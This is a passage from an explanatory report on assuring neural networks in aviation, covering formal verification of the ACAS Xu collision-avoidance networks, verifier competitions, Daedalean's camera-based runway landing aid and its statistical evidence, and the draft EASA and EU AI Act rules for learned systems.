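- If x ≤ 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second passes on −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 1.

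In the toy network, the sign of x determines the state of both neurons. In a larger network, each neuron may be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero) in a different part of the input range. Each undecided neuron doubles the possible number of cases, so ten give up to 1,024, and 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

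### What Reluplex found

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, avoids most of these cases. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and an old and efficient method called simplex can search for a solution. Reluplex starts this search before fixing the neurons. It represents each neuron by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after correcting it five times.

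Reluplex also narrows the possible range of each variable as it runs. If it finds that a neuron's input cannot be negative, it fixes that neuron as on without splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to settle the rest. The table gives their results for the ten properties, with the total run time over all the networks tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
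|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 h |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 h |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 h |
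| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already given some evidence of the discrepancy.

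The Reluplex paper treats the 35 violations of property 2 as acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The judgement may be reasonable, but it changes the pass criterion after the result is known. In a certification project, someone independent would have to review the change.

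Reluplex was a large advance for its time. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex solved all eight simpler test problems about the ACAS Xu networks in at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three of them within the four-hour limit.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

All ten properties concern the network's response at one moment, and a correct response can come too late to prevent a collision. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn started at that moment would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, so every such encounter could end in a collision even if the network satisfied property 3.

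To show that the system prevents collisions, an analyst has to study the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the network's next inputs. One step of the loop looks like this:

1. The previous advisory and τ select one of the 45 networks.
2. The network chooses an advisory.
3. The aircraft turns for one second, and equations of motion give the new positions and headings.

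A simulation repeats these steps from one starting point, but a proof has to repeat them for a set of starting points at once. After a second, the aircraft may be turning left for some starting points and still flying straight for others, so the analysis has to follow both groups, and each may divide again a second later. Verifiers also enclose the possible positions in simple shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess can build up until the shapes include collisions that could never happen.

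In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran avoided some of this difficulty by working backwards from collisions to see whether any could have started from a safe situation. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that every situation within a cell received the same advice. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, all of which favoured the system. When they could not prove safety, they made the grid finer, and they eventually found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, led to a collision.

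These encounters may be rare. Julian and colleagues' simulations, which used a later set of networks, suggest that a network can be about as safe as the lookup table on average. But the collisions Bak and Tran found show that a system can satisfy many properties of single advisories and still allow collisions. Katz and colleagues had also identified this gap and suggested combining Reluplex with existing methods for analysing encounters in which the lookup table issues the advisories.

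### Rounding errors and mistaken proofs

A proof usually treats the network's calculation as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same weights, which can change the advice near a boundary between two advisories.

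The verifier, Reluplex, also rounded its numbers, using ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It checked its accumulated error at intervals and reset part of the calculation if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding can make a verifier wrong in practice. They found inputs that changed a network's answer after a verifier had declared that no such inputs existed.

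Rounding also complicates the comparison of verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits. One tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and the judges might have to accept both answers. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to lie strictly within the range and recomputed each output with one fixed version of the software. This makes the judging repeatable, but a borderline case might still come out differently on another computer. An aircraft manufacturer would have to show that a proof holds for the arithmetic of the flight computer, including its order of operations.

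Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. One of the 2026 benchmarks includes hard-to-find counterexamples to catch tools that declare a false property proved. On that benchmark, the judges penalised the overall winner for one answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, for eight. The concern in DO-178C about faulty test tools applies equally to verifiers. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

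### Keeping the table's answers

Another approach is to stop relying on the network alone. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note that compressing the table with a neural network loses some of its information. They point to a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

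Such a design is practical because the table is finite. Engineers can run the network on all 120 million situations, compare its advisories with the table's, and store the exceptions. For Julian and colleagues' single large network, a 2% error rate means about 2.4 million exceptions. Each exception takes 27 bits to identify the situation and three more to record the right advisory, so the list would need only about 9 MB. In flight, the system would check the list first and use the network only if the situation was not listed.

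A list of correct advisories would not be quite enough for ACAS Xu, because the system also uses the scores behind them. Its sensors are imperfect, so it considers several possible positions for an intruder and combines their scores. It also combines scores when there are several intruders. A wrong score can therefore affect the final advice even if the best advisory in that one situation stays the same. A complete design would also have to correct the scores or limit their errors.

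The hybrid greatly simplifies the audit, because the table is a complete specification and the engineers can check the hybrid against every entry. However, the check covers only the situations in the table, so the system has to round any situation in between to the nearest entry, as the original does. It therefore loses the smooth behaviour that Julian and colleagues credited for the networks' better results in some encounters. The check also shows only that the hybrid matches the table, not that the table is safe.

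### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property, find a counterexample or give up. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of tasks, and α,β-CROWN won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

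α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Much of the progress since Reluplex comes from better bounds. In the toy network, interval arithmetic gave y ≤ 2 because it ignored the connection between the two neurons. A modern tool keeps that connection by drawing a straight line above each ReLU. For x between −1 and 1,

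ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the tool adds the two bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without splitting. In larger networks the lines give somewhat loose bounds, so the tools adjust the lines and split only the neurons that still affect the result. Graphics processors handle many cases at once.

The 2026 contest included properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, a total of 186 tasks. Three tools solved all of them, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The property held in 139 tasks and failed in 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per task, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two and a half hours per network for property 1. Newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

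Results on other networks varied more:

| Subject | Weights and biases per network | Property | Tasks | Solved by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | right advisory for a range of encounters | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | stable, consistent and plausible estimates | 62 | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | same class after small pixel changes | 200 | 80% |
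| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | same class after small pixel changes | 45 | 80% |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 100% |

A task counts as solved whether a tool proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a solved task does not necessarily mean a safe network. For traffic signs, all 36 solved tasks ended in a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's overall figure of 94% also depends on the mix of tasks. Almost a third of them involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and the tool solved all of these. Without them, its share falls to 91%.

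A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network in the contest had 138 million weights and biases, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. On vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, although these networks had fewer than 80,000 weights. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The organisers of that benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would expose few false proofs, and the judges penalised ACT for ten wrong answers elsewhere.

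Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained to handle changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel. It classified 57% of the test photographs correctly, and for 35% a verifier could also prove that no change of that size would alter the answer. Another network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps, classified 84% correctly, and the equivalent proof succeeded for 66%.

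### The missing specification for images

Most of the contest's image properties are versions of local robustness, a form of stability as EASA defines it. For an image with a known label, the tool must prove that the network's classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The property is precise, but it covers only a tiny region around one image, and a person had to supply the label. A photograph of the same runway taken a second later, from a slightly different position, would usually fall outside that region.

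For ACAS Xu, engineers could write "an intruder is directly ahead" as limits on a distance and two angles, but nobody knows how to write "this image contains a runway" as inequalities on pixel brightnesses. A runway can be wet or dry, near or far, in sunlight or shadow, and its pixels can have almost any brightness. A pilot understands the statement "if the image contains a runway, the network will find it," but a verifier cannot prove it without a mathematical definition of which images contain a runway. If engineers could write that definition accurately, they could use it to detect runways and would not need the network.

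A collection of labelled images can only partly replace a definition of the right answer for every image. It gives the right answer only for the images it contains, so it can be used to test a network or, at most, to prove properties of small regions around those images. Even a verifier that solved every task it received would not supply the missing definition.

Researchers can describe some image problems with physical quantities by training a second network, a generator, to produce images from a few numbers and connecting it to the network under test. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, the combined network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering output to stay close to that of a simple formula. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks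 in this benchmark.

These proofs cover a continuous range of positions, which is much closer to what a certifier wants. But they apply only to images the generator can produce, so if it cannot produce snow or a faded centre line, the proofs do not cover those conditions. Someone would also have to show by other means that the generated images match what a real camera sees. Another benchmark computes its images from a detailed 3D scan of a room instead of using a generator. Its properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

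Medical images pose a harder problem. A person can usually confirm that a photograph contains a runway by looking at it, but confirming that a scan shows cancer may require a biopsy or knowing what happens to the patient later. Two scans that look the same can come from one patient with the disease and one without, and in such cases no formula based only on the pixels could be right every time.

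## Evidence for a landing aid that learned from images

The case for a neural network that reads runway images has to rest mainly on its data and measured performance, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a runway. The Swiss company Daedalean worked with two aviation authorities on what such a case should contain. In 2020, Daedalean and EASA published a joint study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), which used a camera-based landing aid as its example. A second joint study in 2021 covered a system that detects other aircraft.

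Daedalean then spent a year with the FAA applying the method to a prototype of the landing aid. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the results in detail in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They were Daedalean employees assessing their own company's product, although FAA staff observed the test flights. The FAA released the report in 2022 without adopting it as policy.

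### From a camera image to a glide path

The landing aid guides small aircraft on final approach in daylight and good visibility. Like an instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground, it shows how far the aircraft is above, below or beside the ideal path. Its only outside sensor is a forward-looking camera, so it could serve as a backup if GPS fails or someone jams it. It works in five steps:

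1. The camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second.
2. One network finds the runways in each image, and conventional software follows them from frame to frame.
3. A second network receives a small crop around the chosen runway and outputs six numbers that describe its outline: the two coordinates of the point where its edges would meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels from that point to the near end of the runway.
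4. A conventional formula combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation.
5. A filter smooths the successive estimates.

The formula needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away. If the database lists a 30-metre runway as 27 metres wide, the system will underestimate the aircraft's distance from it by 10%.

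The display draws the network's outline of the runway over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the outline fits the runway and the width is right, the calculated position will also be right, whatever happened inside the network. An auditor can therefore check individual outputs without understanding the network's weights.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each program, write the code at the bottom, and work up the right side by testing the code, the systems and finally the aircraft. For learned systems, EASA and Daedalean proposed a W. On the first downstroke, developers prepare the data and train the network, and at the middle peak they check the trained network on their own computers. On the second downstroke, they put the network on the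 aircraft's computer, and on the last upstroke they verify that version, the handling of the data and the original requirements.

The code around the network, including the loops that do its arithmetic, still has to meet DO-178C. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the two processes and listed what a learned component would add:

| Evidence under DO-178C | Addition for a learned component |
|---|---|
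| Detailed requirements and software design | Network design, training data and validation data |
| Source code | Weights and the structure of the network |
| Review of the source code | Analysis of the network's performance |
| Tests written from the requirements | Separate test images, run on the training computers and then on the aircraft's |
| Structural coverage | Analysis of whether the test images cover the operating conditions |

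A single image can give a network full structural coverage, so the analysis of operating conditions is far more informative.

### Defining the operational design domain

A measured error rate means little until the developer states the conditions in which it applies. The operational design domain of the landing aid has these main limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
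| Angle of approach | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | up to 5° |
| Visibility | at least 4 km |
| Sun | more than 5° above the horizon |
| Runway | hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

Daedalean also set numerical limits on the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. Software can check these easily, but a photograph of a motorway could meet all of them. Listing every condition that matters is harder. If dirt on the lens degrades the network's performance and nobody has thought of it, the developers will not collect images taken through a dirty lens.

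The domain determines what data are required. Data are complete if they include every kind of condition, and representative if they also include each kind in the proportion that aircraft will meet. To measure completeness, Daedalean divided the ranges of three flight parameters into ten parts each, which gave 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 700. The empty boxes corresponded to dangerous flight situations in which pilots could not easily collect data. Dividing six parameters in the same way would give a million boxes, several times the number of real images the company had, even without accounting for weather or terrain.

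### Keeping the datasets apart

Developers fit the weights to a training set, use a validation set to choose between candidate networks, and keep a test set for the finished network. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones, for training and validation. Annotators marked the runway in each real image by hand, which took about 20 seconds per image and some 1,100 hours in total.

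The developers inspected a random sample of each batch of annotations. They could accept or reject the batch but not correct it, so they could not adjust the annotations to suit their network. Every file in the archive carried its own MD5 digital fingerprint and those of the files it came from, so an auditor could trace the network on the aircraft back to the original flight recordings. MD5 detects accidental changes, but someone inside the company could prepare two different files with the same fingerprint.

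The results varied greatly with the choice of validation images. The table shows one network's errors in estimating the vertical position of the point where the runway's edges would meet. If the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate, the figure in the last column should be about 68%.

| Images kept out of training | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
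|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training flights | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Other approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Other approaches in Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Other approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from the training set | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The random frames were an easy test because they could come from a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On new runways the median error was ten times larger, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. An auditor who saw only the result for random frames would be badly misled about the network's accuracy on new runways.

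Daedalean used validation images instead of collecting a test set, because of the cost and because the design was still changing. The project therefore demonstrated the process but did not produce the evidence that a finished product would need.

### Training and verifying the network

The network learns to estimate its own uncertainty along with the runway's outline. For a single number, the cost that training tries to reduce is, apart from a constant,

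C = ln σ + (estimate − truth)² / 2σ²,

where σ is the uncertainty that the network states. If the estimate is wrong by 2 pixels, a σ of 2 costs 1.19. An overconfident σ of 0.5 costs 7.31, and an overcautious σ of 10 costs 2.32. Training thus pushes σ towards the typical size of the errors, and annotators never have to supply it. But it learns that size from the training images, and nothing forces it to be right on other runways.

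Auditors can also use the history of the training runs as evidence. In Daedalean's first attempt at the runway detector, the loss fell on the training images but rose on the validation images, a sign that the network was memorising. A simpler network trained on more varied images did poorly on both sets. After further adjustments, both losses fell and reached the target. The process requires developers to set the targets beforehand, state the purpose of each experiment, and record enough for someone else to repeat it.

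Daedalean then looked at the images with the largest errors. Most showed runways that were very far away or very close. In one case the annotator had marked the runway wrongly and the network's estimate was correct. The engineers also blurred small squares of an image to see which ones changed the estimate, and found that the runway's corners and edges and the horizon mattered most. This was reassuring, but they cautioned that such tests cannot establish how the network will perform on new images.

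### How many images a guarantee needs

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's error rate on new images can differ from its measured error rate. Suppose that an output counts as an error if the calculated height is wrong by more than a set amount. If the true error rate is p and testers measure a rate of p̂ on n independent images, a general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

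To know the error rate to within 0.001 at 95% confidence, testers need the right-hand side to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.84 million.

Under the 3/n rule, a test on 3,000 images can show that an error rate is below 0.001, but only if there are no errors. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it can require more images than necessary. If the true rate is around 1%, about 38,000 images are enough to estimate it to within 0.001.

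The calculation assumes that the developers chose the network before the test. If they try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, they have to allow for a lucky result in any of the 100, and the requirement rises to about 4.1 million images. For this reason, the developers must not have access to the test set.

It also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If glare causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors remained correlated for about three seconds, so at six frames per second, 18 frames count as roughly one independent image. Recording the equivalent of 1.84 million independent images would therefore take about 1,540 hours, or more than 60,000 approaches of 90 seconds each, compared with 85 hours if every frame were independent.

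Even this is optimistic, because their calculation measures errors relative to each approach's average and so leaves out any error that stays the same throughout an approach. And for a claim about runways the network has never seen, the number of different runways matters more than the number of frames.

Daedalean's worked example assumed a test set of a million images, which would take an estimated 46 hours of flying and six weeks' work by 20 annotators. Since no such set existed, the engineers assumed that it would give the same results as the validation images. They also left out one runway where the errors were strongly biased. Leaving it out is harmless in an illustration, but in a certification project it would undermine the guarantee unless the operational design domain excluded runways of that kind.

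In principle, a developer could avoid the large test by deriving a bound from the training images. But training selects the weights that fit those images best, so the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are M of them,

ε = √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n).

Each of Daedalean's outline networks has about 2.25 million weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these can form 2^72,000,000 different networks. With 200,000 training images, the bound ε on the difference between the two error rates is about 11, which is useless because that difference can't exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 25 trillion images. More refined methods give better bounds, but Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of only about 5% for an image network whose measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend relying on tests for the guarantee and using bounds based on model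 size mainly to detect overly complex networks.

Even a valid bound describes only an average. A network with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could still fail every time on a rare type of runway. That rate is also very far from one failure in a billion flight hours, so the rest of the system has to catch most errors. The filter reduces random errors, but it cannot average out an error that persists from frame to frame. Daedalean's simulations of the filter assumed independent errors, and the engineers acknowledged that a full analysis would have to account for the correlation they had measured.

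### On the aircraft's computer

Developers usually train networks on graphics processors, using software not written to aviation standards. To run the network on an aircraft, they may move it to a specialised chip, round its weights to fewer digits or remove some of them. Any of these changes can alter the outputs, so they have to repeat the evaluation on the final version. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that repeating it reduces the need to scrutinise the training software, because the bound then applies directly to the network installed on the aircraft.

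A graphics processor might also run the network in flight. An appendix to the second CoDANN study examined whether such processors could meet EASA's rules for airborne hardware and multicore processors. The study's first public version left the appendix out for confidentiality, but EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) restored it after Daedalean agreed to make it public.

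The prototype flew in Florida on 31 March 2021, on a Cessna 182 with a commercial graphics processor and experimental software. By the engineers' count it made 18 approaches over two flights. On the first one, it began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. The flights also revealed several problems:

- In sharp turns the system briefly lost the runway, because the computer was so slow that it ran the detector only every 1.4 seconds.
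- On one runway that was not in the training data, it worked in two approaches out of four. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first. The system registered high uncertainty and gave no guidance.
- Between airports it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.
- On another runway it underestimated the distance and height, because the width in the database was slightly wrong.

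The accounts of the evening approaches conflict. Daedalean's engineers wrote that the system gave useful guidance even when the runway was barely visible, and failed to engage only on the last landing, which was well outside its operating limits. According to the same report, the FAA's pilots said the system did not detect the runway in the evening, although they could see it.

These flights are useful mainly for the faults they exposed, several of which were outside the networks. They are weak evidence of reliability, because even 18 perfect approaches would be consistent with a failure rate of about 15%. The engineers also had no reference more precise than GPS, which they treated as having an uncertainty of 10 metres.

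### Confidence and unfamiliar images

The aircraft may encounter conditions that the tests did not cover. In objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 of its Concept Paper, EASA therefore asks developers to provide an indication of confidence in the output, and to monitor whether the inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits.

A confidence estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often and how badly the network is wrong. In the validation table, 73% of the errors on random frames fell within the stated uncertainty, close to the ideal 68%. On new runways, where a pilot would most need a warning, only 23% did, so the network was badly overconfident there.

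Daedalean also ran four copies of the outline network, trained from different starting weights, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The copies had the same design and training data, so they may make the same mistakes, as separately written versions of conventional programs often do. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a full assessment to check for such shared failures.

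They tested this detector on validation images and on crops that the first network had mistaken for runways. At the chosen setting, it accepted 96.4% of the genuine runways, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted were runways. The genuine runways it rejected were distant, very close or hard to see. If these rejections were spread evenly, the system would discard a good frame about every five seconds and the filter could bridge the gaps, but in practice they would cluster near the limits of the domain.

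These results cover one kind of unfamiliar image and provide little evidence about snow or a damaged lens. The flights did not test the detector because it was unfinished and Daedalean had switched it off. The design also checks the aircraft's rough position against the operating limits, but it takes that position from another system, such as GPS. If the landing aid is replacing a failed GPS receiver, the check will need a different source for the position.

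### The unfinished standard

In 2021 Balduzzi and colleagues expected the joint committee to publish ED-324/ARP6983, its standard for learning assurance, by the end of 2022. A first ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE then aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

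The first issue will cover only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service. Developers are not allowed to use it if the hazard assessment calls for an assurance level stricter than C. A landing aid that advises a pilot might fall within this limit, but one that lands an aircraft by itself probably would not, since a wrong position estimate could destroy the aircraft.

EASA's guidance is also incomplete. The agency planned to fill in its accepted methods partly from MLEAP, an EU-funded project on assessing the data, generalisation and robustness of learned systems. EASA is now moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report on demonstrations of cockpit and other systems in Cologne.

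The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours gradual introduction, beginning with uses where failure does less harm, and treats systems that stop learning before use separately from those that continue. The FAA and NASA are also considering a different basis for approval, called the Overarching Properties. A developer has to argue that a product has three of them:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly describe what the product should do.
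- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for is harmless.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied these properties to a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed level A, the strictest assurance level, to make the exercise demanding.

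Innocuity is especially difficult to show for a network, because nobody can tell which of its weights are necessary. Paul and colleagues therefore connect evidence about the network, such as its accuracy and training data, to hazards for the whole aircraft. They also write requirements to address the risks of an unpredictable "black-box" component. Under this approach, an opaque network could in principle be acceptable if the surrounding system kept its errors harmless, so explainability would be one source of evidence among several. The FAA funded the study but has not adopted it as policy, and Paul and colleagues say the method needs more work.

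### What became of the landing aid

In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would prioritize uncrewed aircraft. When it completed the purchase in January 2026, Destinus said that Daedalean's team would continue its civil work, including pilot assistance and navigation (Destinus, 2026). In ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), Destinus's chief executive also spoke of using Daedalean's expertise in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones. Civil certification rules do not apply to military aircraft, so this military work is unlikely to add to the public evidence.

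There appears to be no public record of a certificate for the landing aid, or for any other learned system in a safety-related role on board a civil aircraft.

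## Explanations and flight records in Europe's draft aviation rules

Very little of the EU's AI Act applies directly to aircraft, so learned systems such as the landing aid will come under rules made through aviation law. Article 108 links the Act to aviation law by amending the Basic Regulation. Under the amendment, when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 108*).

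The duty falls on the Commission, which adopts the binding rules, and in practice on EASA, which drafts them and writes the detailed specifications under them. A manufacturer still deals with EASA and does not need a second approval under the AI Act. The high-risk requirements that matter most for explanations and records are record-keeping (Article 12), transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). These requirements must be "taken into account", a loose instruction that lets EASA adapt them to the cockpit instead of copying them.

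Article 108 at first covered only some of the Commission's powers to make aviation rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI later extended the duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. A commentary on it, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, quotes a recital that calls the change a "technical correction" and leaves aviation's own authorities and approval methods in place.

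### The state of the drafts

EASA intended Issue 02 of its Concept Paper as a basis for formal rules. It published the first formal draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and accepted public comments until 10 February 2026. EASA wants to use the draft first for the areas named in Article 108 and later for the rest of aviation.

This generic first draft describes what makes an AI system trustworthy but does not connect that description to the existing rules for aircraft, crews or air traffic control. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would do so, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. In September 2026 EASA described the first proposal to Asia-Pacific authorities without mentioning a second.

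Meanwhile, EASA's exploratory work has moved ahead of the rules. Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers systems that operate without constant human supervision. EASA took comments until 12 August and still labels the paper "proposed" on its consultation page. It calls this the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap.

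Applicants have not been able to wait for the draft rules to be finished. A consultation by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) includes a special condition, a set of requirements for a design that the normal rules do not cover. The text, the CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, explains that EASA had received a proposal to embed a deep neural network in a product undergoing certification. It refers to the first issue of the Concept Paper.

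### Levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have relative to the person using them. The table combines EASA's level descriptions from September 2026 with the examples and explanation needs in Issue 02.

| Level | What the system does | Example | Explanation the user needs in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user | Background processing of sensor data | None |
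| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Better display of nearby traffic | As for existing equipment |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggested diversion airport | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | Acts within a fixed division of tasks, under supervision | Automatic configuration for landing | Feedback and reasons for its actions |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, and tasks can shift between them | Virtual co-pilot | Reasons the person can question and discuss |
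| 3A | Operates independently, but a person can override it | Several drones managed by one person | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Operates with no user | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The need to explain things to a user grows with the system's authority, then disappears at Level 3B, where there is no user. In contrast, EASA expects explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators at every level from 1 to 3, in a depth that depends mainly on how much harm a failure could cause. Even a Level 1B assistant could therefore need extensive technical evidence if a bad suggestion could lead to an accident.

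At Level 3, human oversight is difficult even to define. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that Issue 03 proposes two forms: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate automatic system imitates a watchful human. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, although delegated oversight stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. An automatic overseer would also need its own supporting evidence, and if it had learned from similar data, it might miss the same dangers as the system it monitors.

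### From Issue 02 to the November 2025 draft

*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone regulation website 120magl, is the most detailed public summary of NPA 2025-07. According to this summary, the draft keeps much of Issue 02: the focus on Levels 1 and 2, the stated operating conditions, assurance that rises with risk, and explanations for users. AIN reports that the draft also keeps ethics.

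The draft excludes several kinds of system:

- those whose failure could be catastrophic
- those that go on learning in service
- hybrids of learned and symbolic AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check.

For landing aids, the first exclusion would probably have much the same effect as the limit to level C in ED-324/ARP6983.

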